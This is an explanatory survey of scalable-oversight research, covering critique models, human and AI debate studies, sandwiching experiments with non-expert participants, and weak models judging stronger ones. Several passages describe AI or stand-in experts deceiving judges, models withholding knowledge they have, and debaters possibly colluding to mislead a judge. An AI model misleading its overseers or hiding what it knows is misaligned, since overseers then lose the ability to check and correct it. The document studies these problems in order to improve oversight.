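Labellers rated human critiques as helpful substantially more often than the model's, so the model was not narrowly superhuman at finding flaws. The labellers had plenty of room to improve, since they missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws on their own. But they could do the task in about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues list its lack of difficulty as a limitation. The critique model had learned from the same pool of labellers, so the researchers saw themselves as using it to make those labellers more careful. That is useful, but it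 is different from helping people judge something beyond their understanding. The researchers called their results a proof of concept and warned that the results might not hold for harder tasks.

An appendix to "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" describes how Cotra's sandwiching design could be applied to this work, with critiques helping the less knowledgeable judges, but the researchers did not run this version.

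### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

A model that critiques answers is of limited use if it fails to describe some of the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model both to judge, yes or no, whether an answer contained a flaw and to describe flaws in words, and they compared the two abilities.

The researchers had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people rated how valid and serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less damaging critique. If the first method selects better answers, the model has some information about their quality that its critiques don't convey.

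On the summaries, the models' critiques did worse than their verdicts, by about the same margin for small and large models. The critiques also did worse on a logic puzzle, but they did better on sums with six-digit numbers and on a set of reading questions. In these artificial tasks, a program with access to the correct answers checked every critique, which gave the critiques an advantage. Overall, the researchers found no clear sign that larger models close the gap, and concluded that even larger models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

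The result matters for elicitation because this kind of assistance only works for problems that the model can put into words. However, the model may judge an answer correctly without having an explanation that it leaves unstated. The researchers suggest that it might recognize a labeller's writing style and have learned that this person's answers tend to have more flaws. It would then have a reason to doubt the answer but no particular flaw to report.

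### Arguments for both answers

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The questions were about the same kind of short stories that Bowman and colleagues later chose for the first full sandwiching experiment. For each question, Parrish and colleagues kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

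No AI model took part. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and write short arguments for assigned answers, each with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus when their argument persuaded a judge, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The arguments were meant to become training data for models, and the study tested whether they would be worth imitating.

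The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material before choosing an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers in earlier tests and had also seemed the most tempting to people who had read the whole story. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The three groups ranked in the same order on the other questions.

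So the judges benefited from the evidence the writers selected but not from the writers' reasoning, which may have done slight harm. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and decided to ignore them, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the others. Judges were also somewhat more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument or more quotations, whether or not it was correct.

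The short time limit does not seem to explain the result. Most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, and pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues suspected the problem was that each writer had argued for one answer without responding to the other side. Debate might be valuable because someone can point out what is wrong with a misleading argument.

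### A second round

They tested this conjecture later in the year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), hiring writers to respond directly to the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better half of a group of 32 freelancers, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges could abstain if they were unsure.

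One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the correct answer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other writer replies that this argument is deceptive and that, judging by the context, the masters are probably bounty hunters. A judge who has not read the whole story has to decide which writer is trying to mislead them.

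When the judges had only a mild incentive to abstain, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% with the story and all the quotations. When they also had the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The researchers then changed the payments so that it made sense to answer only when at least 75% sure. The judges abstained more often, and the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%). None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

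The arguments were well written, so bad writing does not explain the poor result. Team members read a sample and rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, with slightly higher scores for those on the correct side. At least 85% of the replies in the sample clearly addressed the argument they were meant to answer. But the readers noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, so both answers could be defended and one was only better or more complete. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate.

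They concluded that debate does not help with this kind of question and may do harm when people have little reason to abstain. They thought it might still work for highly technical tasks. Later debate studies found benefits in other set-ups.

Both studies met Ziegler's first criterion, because the story questions came with correct answers. The judges also had room to improve, since they got about a quarter of the questions wrong or left them unanswered. Debate was a reasonable approach, supported by a theoretical argument. But neither study used a model. Writers stood in for a future system with more knowledge than its judges, and nobody knew whether a real system would produce similar arguments.

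### Why critiques might have done better

The studies of critiques and debate measured different things, so their results do not show that critiques work and debate does not. Saunders and colleagues got their clear result by counting the flaws that people found, while Parrish and colleagues counted correct choices between two answers. When Saunders and colleagues also tested a choice between two options, they could not detect a reliable benefit from the model's critiques either.

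No experiment compared critiques with arguments on the same task, so explanations for any remaining difference are conjecture. One plausible reason is that a critique gives the reader something definite to check. A labeller who is told that a summary omits the video game can look for it in the text, and loses only a little time if the critique is wrong. A debate argument has to be believed or rejected as a whole. For every question about the short stories, judges saw one honest and one misleading argument, equally polished, and writers earned more for the misleading ones, so the two may have cancelled each other out.

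The results may also depend on how much information people had without the model's help. Judges in the debate studies already had the best quotations for each side and could look at the story themselves, so the arguments could add less. In the critique experiment, labellers who worked alone had only the passage and the summary.

Saunders and colleagues offer a further reason, based on a small debate experiment in which models did all the judging. They had a model critique an honest summary and a misleading one, then used its ratings of the critiques' helpfulness to decide which summary was worse. This method identified the honest summary less reliably than the model's yes-or-no verdict, even when the model could pick its best critique from many. They suggest that this form of debate needs a reliable way to tell serious critiques from petty ones. People who see several critiques at once can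 make that distinction themselves, so even an unreliable critic may be of some use.

The original conjecture about the number of rounds has found little support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two in debates between trained models. Two turns is still a short debate, so a much longer one might still help.

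### Why so little followed

That is a guess about researchers' tastes, and expense is probably another reason. Wu and colleagues' labellers would have needed about 1,000 hours just to read the 40 test books twice. Saunders and colleagues warn that their experiment would be hard to repeat because it requires large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. The reviewer had also suggested several projects along the lines of Cotra's post, all still unfinished, and allowed that the research might just need more time.

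## What did the first sandwiching experiment test and find?

In November 2022, 20 months after Cotra's post, Bowman and colleagues published the first experiment based directly on her proposal. Anthropic ran it with Surge AI, a company that recruits people to label data. The paper also describes how a full programme of sandwiching experiments should work, and that programme is more demanding than the experiment they ran.

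### Three roles and two loops

The design keeps Cotra's three roles (non-expert participants, a model and experts), but the experts take part only at the end, to judge how well the participants did. The participants understand the task and want to do it well, and the model should have most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires.

The participants work in what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop. They try to get the model to perform the task well, revising their approach based on the results until they are convinced they have succeeded. They are not allowed to use any help from experts, including anything experts have written. In Cotra's health example, they could not consult the medical literature, but they might ask the model the same question in many ways and accept only advice that it gives consistently and supports with sensible evidence.

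Once the participants say they have finished, the experts compare the model with a version they have carefully supervised themselves. The researchers use the result to improve the oversight technique and then start the inner loop again. This outer loop ends when the researchers can say whether any technique of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often they fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

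Only the inner loop would exist outside the laboratory, so techniques have to succeed there on the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. The participants' decision to stop is therefore an important part of the test. If they get good answers but can't tell that the answers are good, they haven't solved the problem, because they might stop at bad answers another time.

### Two simplifications

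Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways for their first trial, and expected later researchers to restore what they had left out.

Participants could only talk to the model, whereas Cotra had wanted non-experts to train it. Bowman and colleagues argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as informative as a success in the full design. If people can reliably get good answers through conversation, those answers are already useful, and developers could probably use them to train the model afterwards. A failure would be less informative, since training the model or examining its internals might have succeeded where conversation did not. The experiment scores the answers that people give after talking to the model, so even a success would not show whether a model trained on those answers would improve or would pick up the participants' mistakes.

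The other simplification was to replace the experts with an answer key. This makes scoring easy, but it limits researchers to tasks such as multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the advice and stories that Cotra had in mind. It also removes the expert-supervised version, which would have shown the best performance that good supervision could get from the model. Without it, if the participants fall short, researchers can't tell whether the cause is their supervision or the model's lack of ability.

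### Exam questions and stories

One task was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. Bowman and colleagues expected the model to know many facts that the participants didn't, but to be poor at combining them. The other task was QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories, with a five-minute limit per question.

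Surge AI hired ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Any benefit from practice would therefore have raised the unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful using RLHF. The instructions for the story task warned participants that the assistant would get fewer than three-quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer.

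Participants could ask the assistant anything. They could also press a reset button, which removed the conversation from the model's input but left it on the participant's screen. The researchers had noticed that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so resetting was often the best way to check whether it would repeat a claim. Participants then chose an answer and one of five levels of confidence.

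Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues allowed this departure from the sandwiching design so that people could find out which strategies worked. Participants seem to have learned little from the answers, because their accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But because of the feedback, they never had to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough.

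### A question about a farmer's land

In one MMLU question, a widower sells part of his farm to a development company. The deed requires anyone who later divides the land to make each lot at least two acres and build only single-family homes. The question is whether this provision is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

The participant first described the sale to the assistant without giving it the options. The assistant called the provision a restrictive covenant, which was not one of the options, so the participant asked for other names for it. None of those matched an option either.

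After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of the three kinds of covenant. The assistant explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something and an affirmative covenant is a promise to do something. It also explained that an easement lets someone use another person's land for a particular purpose. The participant then asked which one would cover a restriction on lot size and type of dwelling, and the assistant said a negative covenant.

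The participant reset the conversation once more, pasted in the whole scenario with all four options, and got the same answer, which was correct. By then the participant had the assistant's answer and also definitions to compare with the deed, and could see for themselves that the provision forbids something.

The same sort of questioning failed on a psychology question that asked which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The correct answer is authoritarian. In separate conversations, the participant asked the assistant whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work and whether authoritarian leadership had. The assistant said no both times and recommended more democratic styles, so the participant chose the democratic option.

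The assistant said in one conversation that laissez-faire leadership produced the least work and in the other that authoritarian leadership was the least effective, which was a warning sign. But it was consistent about the claim that mattered, and a participant who did not know the experiment had no way to check that claim. Repeated questioning can expose a model's uncertainty, but it does little to catch a mistake the model makes every time.

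### Accuracy and confidence

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from the results for each task. Without help, the person excluded from the MMLU results had scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the excluded person had scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Excluding such people is reasonable because the design requires non-experts, and someone who already outperforms the model doesn't qualify. But it also makes it harder to notice cases in which the assistant doesn't help.

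The table gives the results for the remaining four people on each task. Answers given with more confidence counted for more in the combined votes.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided (average) | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Four people, unaided, combined vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
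| Model, after seeing five solved questions | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

Bowman and colleagues summarize this as a lead for assisted people of about 10 points over the model alone and up to 36 points over unaided people. The 10-point figure compares the average assisted person with the strongest version of the model, which wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered based on the attempt that a reward model rated highest. The 36-point figure is the rise in the accuracy of the combined vote on QuALITY, from 50% to 86%. The average individual gained about 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU.

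QuALITY's stories suit a sandwiching experiment better than MMLU's exam questions. On QuALITY, the best version of the model scored well above unaided people and well below readers with unlimited time, who scored 93.5%. On MMLU, the combined vote of four unaided people did as well as the best version of the model, which had seen five questions with their correct answers. The expert score of 90% is the dataset creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would achieve. The gain from assistance is also less certain on MMLU. The combined vote improved by 12 points, which is close to what chance could produce when each vote covers only 100 questions.

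Overseers need to know when to trust their answers, as well as to answer accurately. Calibration error measures the gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy. If participants are right on 39% of the answers they gave 42% confidence, the error at that confidence level is 3 percentage points. The researchers average these errors across the five confidence levels.

On MMLU, the assistant made people more accurate but less well calibrated. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, which left the two much closer together. A likely reason for the difference is that people could check the assistant's claims against the QuALITY stories, whereas the exam questions gave them no text to search. They asked the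 assistant for quotations and searched the story for them, or looked for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun".

The group was overconfident even in its surest answers. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

### What the researchers claimed

Bowman and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They claim that existing question sets can support sandwiching experiments, and that people talking to an unreliable model can get better answers than either the people or the model alone. They chose free conversation because it was an obvious baseline, and did not expect it to be the most fruitful approach in the end.

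"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" explicitly rejects the conclusion that conversation will be good enough for overseeing more capable systems. Besides the simplified design, the visible answers and the missing participants, it notes that people accepted plausible false claims, which would be unacceptable where mistakes have serious consequences. It also suggests that the model may have had useful information that it would not produce when simply asked. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had already had some training for this task, and oversight will matter most on less familiar tasks.

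"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" interprets the improvement from human questioning as initial evidence that the model was misaligned in the paper's sense, meaning that it had knowledge it did not apply when asked directly. That would make the experiment a case of elicitation. This inference is more doubtful, because the improvement could also have come from knowledge that the people supplied.

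### Questioning or pooled knowledge?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data to examine this possibility. They found that assisted participants were significantly less likely to answer MMLU questions correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange, and they saw the same pattern in a replication. Participants might have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They would then score higher than either people or the model alone, even if no one had judged the model's claims.

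By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the entire gain on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. Copying a model that is right 57% of the time, instead of guessing, raises the score to about 76%, and the assisted participants averaged 75.4%. The calculation makes two favorable assumptions, that people know exactly which answers they know and that the model does no worse on the questions they find hard.

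The length of the conversations is not conclusive either, since people may talk longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation does not extend easily to QuALITY. In that task, the person could search the story and the model had received all of it, so they had different strengths to combine.

The strategy matters because it stops working as models improve. Once supervisors have little knowledge that the model lacks, those who always defer to it will do about as well as those who try to judge its answers.

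Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They chose subjects that the participants were unlikely to know and gave participants the questioning strategies that had seemed useful in 2022. The model's direct answer was correct on three of each participant's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%.

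In a second study, 106 freelancers saw the model's answer to each question and then had about 20 minutes for online research. One group also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. That group scored 73% and the other 74%. Neither did better than it would have by accepting every answer. Participants' confidence in the model's answers also grew during the research, even when the answers were wrong.

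These results do not contradict those of Bowman and colleagues, since the people, questions and models were all different. The participants in the first study also spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. The results still show that a sandwiching experiment needs simple deference as a baseline, and that this baseline is hard to beat when people know little about the subject.

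### Debate between unreliable experts

In free conversation, the non-expert has to discover what is wrong with an answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a second expert could help. The paper describes the study as a variant of sandwiching, with skilled people standing in for powerful future models. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges.

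Each question came from the hardest part of QuALITY and had one correct and one incorrect answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified. The judge could reply, ask questions and decide when to stop.

For comparison, Michael and colleagues used what they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. In half of these sessions the expert had to argue for the wrong answer, a deliberately harsh imitation of RLHF. The consultant got twice as much space, so the judge saw about the same amount of text per round.

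Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. Because some questions were faulty or ambiguous, Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Debate judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, so they had not simply pieced it together from quotations.

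Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, the cause was often an avoidable mistake. The honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of these debates, and the judge had stopped too soon in a third of them.

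The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, but they were still overconfident in their most confident judgments. In human debates, judgments made with at least 95% confidence were correct 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalized such errors heavily. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who immediately answered 50–50 would score −1, while one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3, even without extra rounds. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better on average by immediately answering 50–50.

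Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges answered correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as the human experts and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

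Michael and colleagues find it encouraging that as the experts became more skilled, from GPT-4 to human debaters, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. If this continued, debate would become more useful just as models became harder to supervise. But the trend is based on only two levels of skill, and the scores with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from either of the human scores. The researchers also added consultancy and the AI experts several months into the project, when a somewhat different group of people was taking part.

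The two earlier debate studies with these stories had found no benefit, but their judges could look at the story themselves. In this experiment, the judges depended on the experts for all their evidence, and debate was compared with a single expert who was dishonest half the time. The result shows that an opposing expert helps when the judge can't check the source. It is weaker evidence about experts whose advantage lies in reasoning or years of training, since these judges could have learned what the experts knew by reading a short story.

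### Do the tasks still fit today's models?

Sandwiching requires a model that does better than non-experts but worse than experts, and the best models no longer clearly do worse than experts on MMLU. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The o1 score is slightly above 89.8%, a more precise form of the expert estimate that Bowman and colleagues used, though expert performance was never measured directly. Researchers can still use an answer key to check people's judgements, but a leading model alone would now score higher than the assisted participants did in 2022.

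The evidence on QuALITY is older. On the leaderboard on New York University's *QuALITY* page, which dates from September 2024, the best system scored 83.1%, against 93.5% for people with unlimited time and 66.9% for the best version of Anthropic's 2022 model. The best system was therefore about 10 points below people. Models have improved so much since then that this gap has probably shrunk or disappeared, though the leaderboard is too old to show this. Many of the stories are also in the public domain. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen them in training, and a model that remembers a story would be a poor substitute for a judge who hasn't read it.

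Harder questions would restore the gap, but perhaps only briefly. When researchers created GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in late 2023, experts with PhD-level training scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models overtook the experts within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more generally that tests meant to last for years are becoming too easy within months. Researchers therefore have little time to recruit participants, run the inner loop and improve a technique before the experts lose their lead.

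The gap between models and experts may last longer on work that is more complex than answering multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers professional tasks in 44 occupations, graders rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as the experts' in just under half of comparisons. But the graders often disagreed with each other, so these tasks lack the clear answer key that made the 2022 experiment easy to score.

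It is now less clear that even doctors, the experts in Cotra's original example, outperform models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which a system built from language models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to search for information or consult colleagues, and the study came from a company that sells such technology. Specialists with their usual resources might still do better, but researchers would have to establish that before using them as the experts in a sandwiching experiment.

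## When can a weaker model stand in for the non-expert human?

In July 2022, four months before his team published the first sandwiching experiment, Samuel Bowman wrote a blog post about whether a weaker language model could replace the non-expert human to speed up such experiments. He was on sabbatical at Anthropic, where the question had come up several times. He found the idea hard to refute in individual cases, so he tried to work out which experiments it would suit.

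Experiments with people are slow. Researchers have to design a way for participants to use the model, which may take many attempts to get right. Each task takes a participant at least tens of minutes of hard thinking, and the researchers need enough repetitions to measure average performance. Bowman estimated that setting up a large enough experiment usually takes several weeks. With a model in the participant's place, researchers could try a new strategy in a few hours.

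In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model takes over only the non-expert's role. A stronger model still acts as the assistant, and an answer key or a group of experts still supplies the ground truth. Researchers restrict the weaker model so that it can't do the task alone, but it has to be good enough to make a serious attempt at supervising. This gives them more tasks to choose from, because a task only has to be too hard for some weakened model, not for most people.

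Bowman gave two examples. In one, a small model judges a debate between two more capable models about an MMLU exam question, with one debater arguing for the wrong answer. A better form of debate should lead the judge to the right answer more often. In the other, a model that can process only a little text at a time answers questions about a long document by consulting a model that can process much more.

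### Why the two models need different aims

Suppose a small model answers 50% of exam questions correctly and a large one answers 80%, and the same company has trained both in the same way to be helpful. The large model has no reason to mislead the small one, so the small model does best by forwarding every question to the large one and copying its answer. It scores 80%, which looks like a success, but it has not supervised anything. Bowman considered this the main difficulty with his idea. If the models differ only in capability, the weaker one's best strategy is trivial and the experiment does not test oversight.

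The researchers therefore have to add a conflict of aims. Debate already includes one, because one debater must defend the wrong answer. Consultancy, as Michael and colleagues ran it, also includes one, because the lone expert argues for the wrong answer half the time.

This solution works only for methods in which a model tries to win or to mislead. In Bowman's long-document example, the conflict is much weaker. The prompt warns the questioner that the assistant is not always consistent or trustworthy and needs thorough cross-examination. Bowman expected this arrangement to be brittle and was unsure whether researchers could learn anything important without an explicit conflict.

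One commenter suggested using chess, where researchers can control how bad the advice is. A weak chess program would play against itself with move suggestions from a strong program, but some suggestions would be random or would look sensible to a weak player and lose the game. The weak program would then train on those games. If it still reached the strong program's level, it would have learned to use an unreliable adviser. The commenter admitted that this reduced the problem to learning from a noisy signal, and Bowman was not sure that noise posed a problem specific to alignment. Random mistakes tend to average out over many games, but an adviser with its own aims could make the same kind of mistake every time.

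Bowman also noted that researchers who work without human participants get no practice in organizing studies with them or in dealing with the particular ways a model's aims differ from a person's. He still gave priority to ordinary sandwiching in his own work, because any plausible way of aligning a model will need some human input. Artificial sandwiching was a way to test ideas with fewer resources first.

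Another commenter thought the debate example missed what made sandwiching interesting, which was that a person has to convey what they want and the model has to learn it, even when the model is more competent than the person. A small model that judges a debate may answer more questions correctly, but the large models learn nothing about its goal. Multiple-choice questions leave out this problem because the goal is already fixed. The commenter would have given the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and let it interact with the large one until a slightly modified large model did what the prompt asked. This is closer to Cotra's original idea of non-experts training a model on fuzzy tasks. The largest studies that followed used debate and questions with two possible answers, so the objection applies to them too.

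### Judges who cannot read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the same task to model judges and human judges. As in Michael and colleagues' set-up, the debaters could read a QuALITY story and the judge could not. The judge did not otherwise have to be weaker than the debaters, and GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, served as both debater and judge.

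Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. For every argument, the software generated 16 drafts and kept the one that a model in the judge's position rated most persuasive. It also marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. The human results come from 21 people, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
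| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (earlier estimate) |

Debate helped both model and human judges most, raising accuracy by 28 points for each. Consultancy raised it by 6 points for models and 18 for people. A team that tested only models would have picked the right method but overestimated its lead over consultancy, which was 22 points with model judges and 10 with human judges. These differences are approximate because Khan and colleagues measured unaided people on a separate set of 24 questions.

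The models also had weaknesses that would matter if they stood in for people. They preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some verdicts, and GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident in both. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had models judge every debate in both orders to reduce these effects. The models were also overconfident in debates, while people were underconfident.

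Human judges may not be persuaded by the same arguments as model judges. In a tournament judged by models, GPT-3.5 was a much weaker debater than Claude 2.1, but human judges were about equally accurate with either debater. This matters because researchers often use a model's verdicts to select better debaters. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. They could compare only a few levels of skill with human judges, who were also most accurate with the strongest debaters.

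Debate did not help when the judge had all the information. In an appendix, Khan and colleagues describe a trial very close to Bowman's first example. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU and did no better than when it answered the questions directly. The researchers suspected Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing the arguments. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten question sets.

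The conflict between the debaters' aims was also less reliable in practice than in theory. Because developers had trained these models to be honest, a debater told to defend a wrong answer would often concede. If this happened every time, the judge would score 100% and the researchers would learn nothing about debate. Khan and colleagues recommend the QuALITY stories partly because a debater can usually find quotations that make the wrong answer plausible. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that more capable debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

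### Judges with less ability

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges that lacked ability as well as judges that lacked information. Like Bowman and colleagues, they used an answer key instead of experts, but they also replaced the non-experts with models, which made the study cheaper and faster. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about 5 million language model calls. Recruiting people on that scale would not have been feasible.

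The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small model that anyone can download. Three tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden material, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was its lower ability. The last task combined text with images.

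Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with a judge who simply answers the question is less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
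| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to get much out of the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its results on tasks with nothing hidden are not evidence about supervising a stronger model. On those tasks, debate brought the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a small benefit or none. On the task with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

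The judge has to be weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them, and this range may be narrow. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A careful person might have used that information. The researchers also suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions but not to judge debates. A poor result could therefore come from the judge rather than the method.

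Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant can't choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the strong model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, this answer was right 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with a lone consultant would be right just as often. Bowman's difficulty returns here, because the strong model is usually right and a judge can score well by deferring to it.

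The judges scored higher on those tasks with a lone consultant than with a debate, but they found the consultant about as convincing when its answer was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. If developers used the verdicts to train the lone consultant, they would often reward its mistakes, even though the judges' average accuracy looked good. Experiments with deferential judges should therefore report the judges' accuracy separately for cases where the strong model is wrong.

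### Newer models and human judges

There is better evidence from more recent models that debate helps when no information is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, without making any model argue against its own view. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this with a judge that saw only the proposer's output, and scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions.

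The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The pairings it helped included Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, a 20-billion-parameter model judged a 120-billion-parameter model. The judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was also present.

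Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on a weak judge. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few for a general rule, and that the successful ones also involved the most capable models. The judges in those pairings scored within 3 points of the critic, so they might have done about as well by copying its verdict. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

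None of this shows whether people would react the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models as judges of debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

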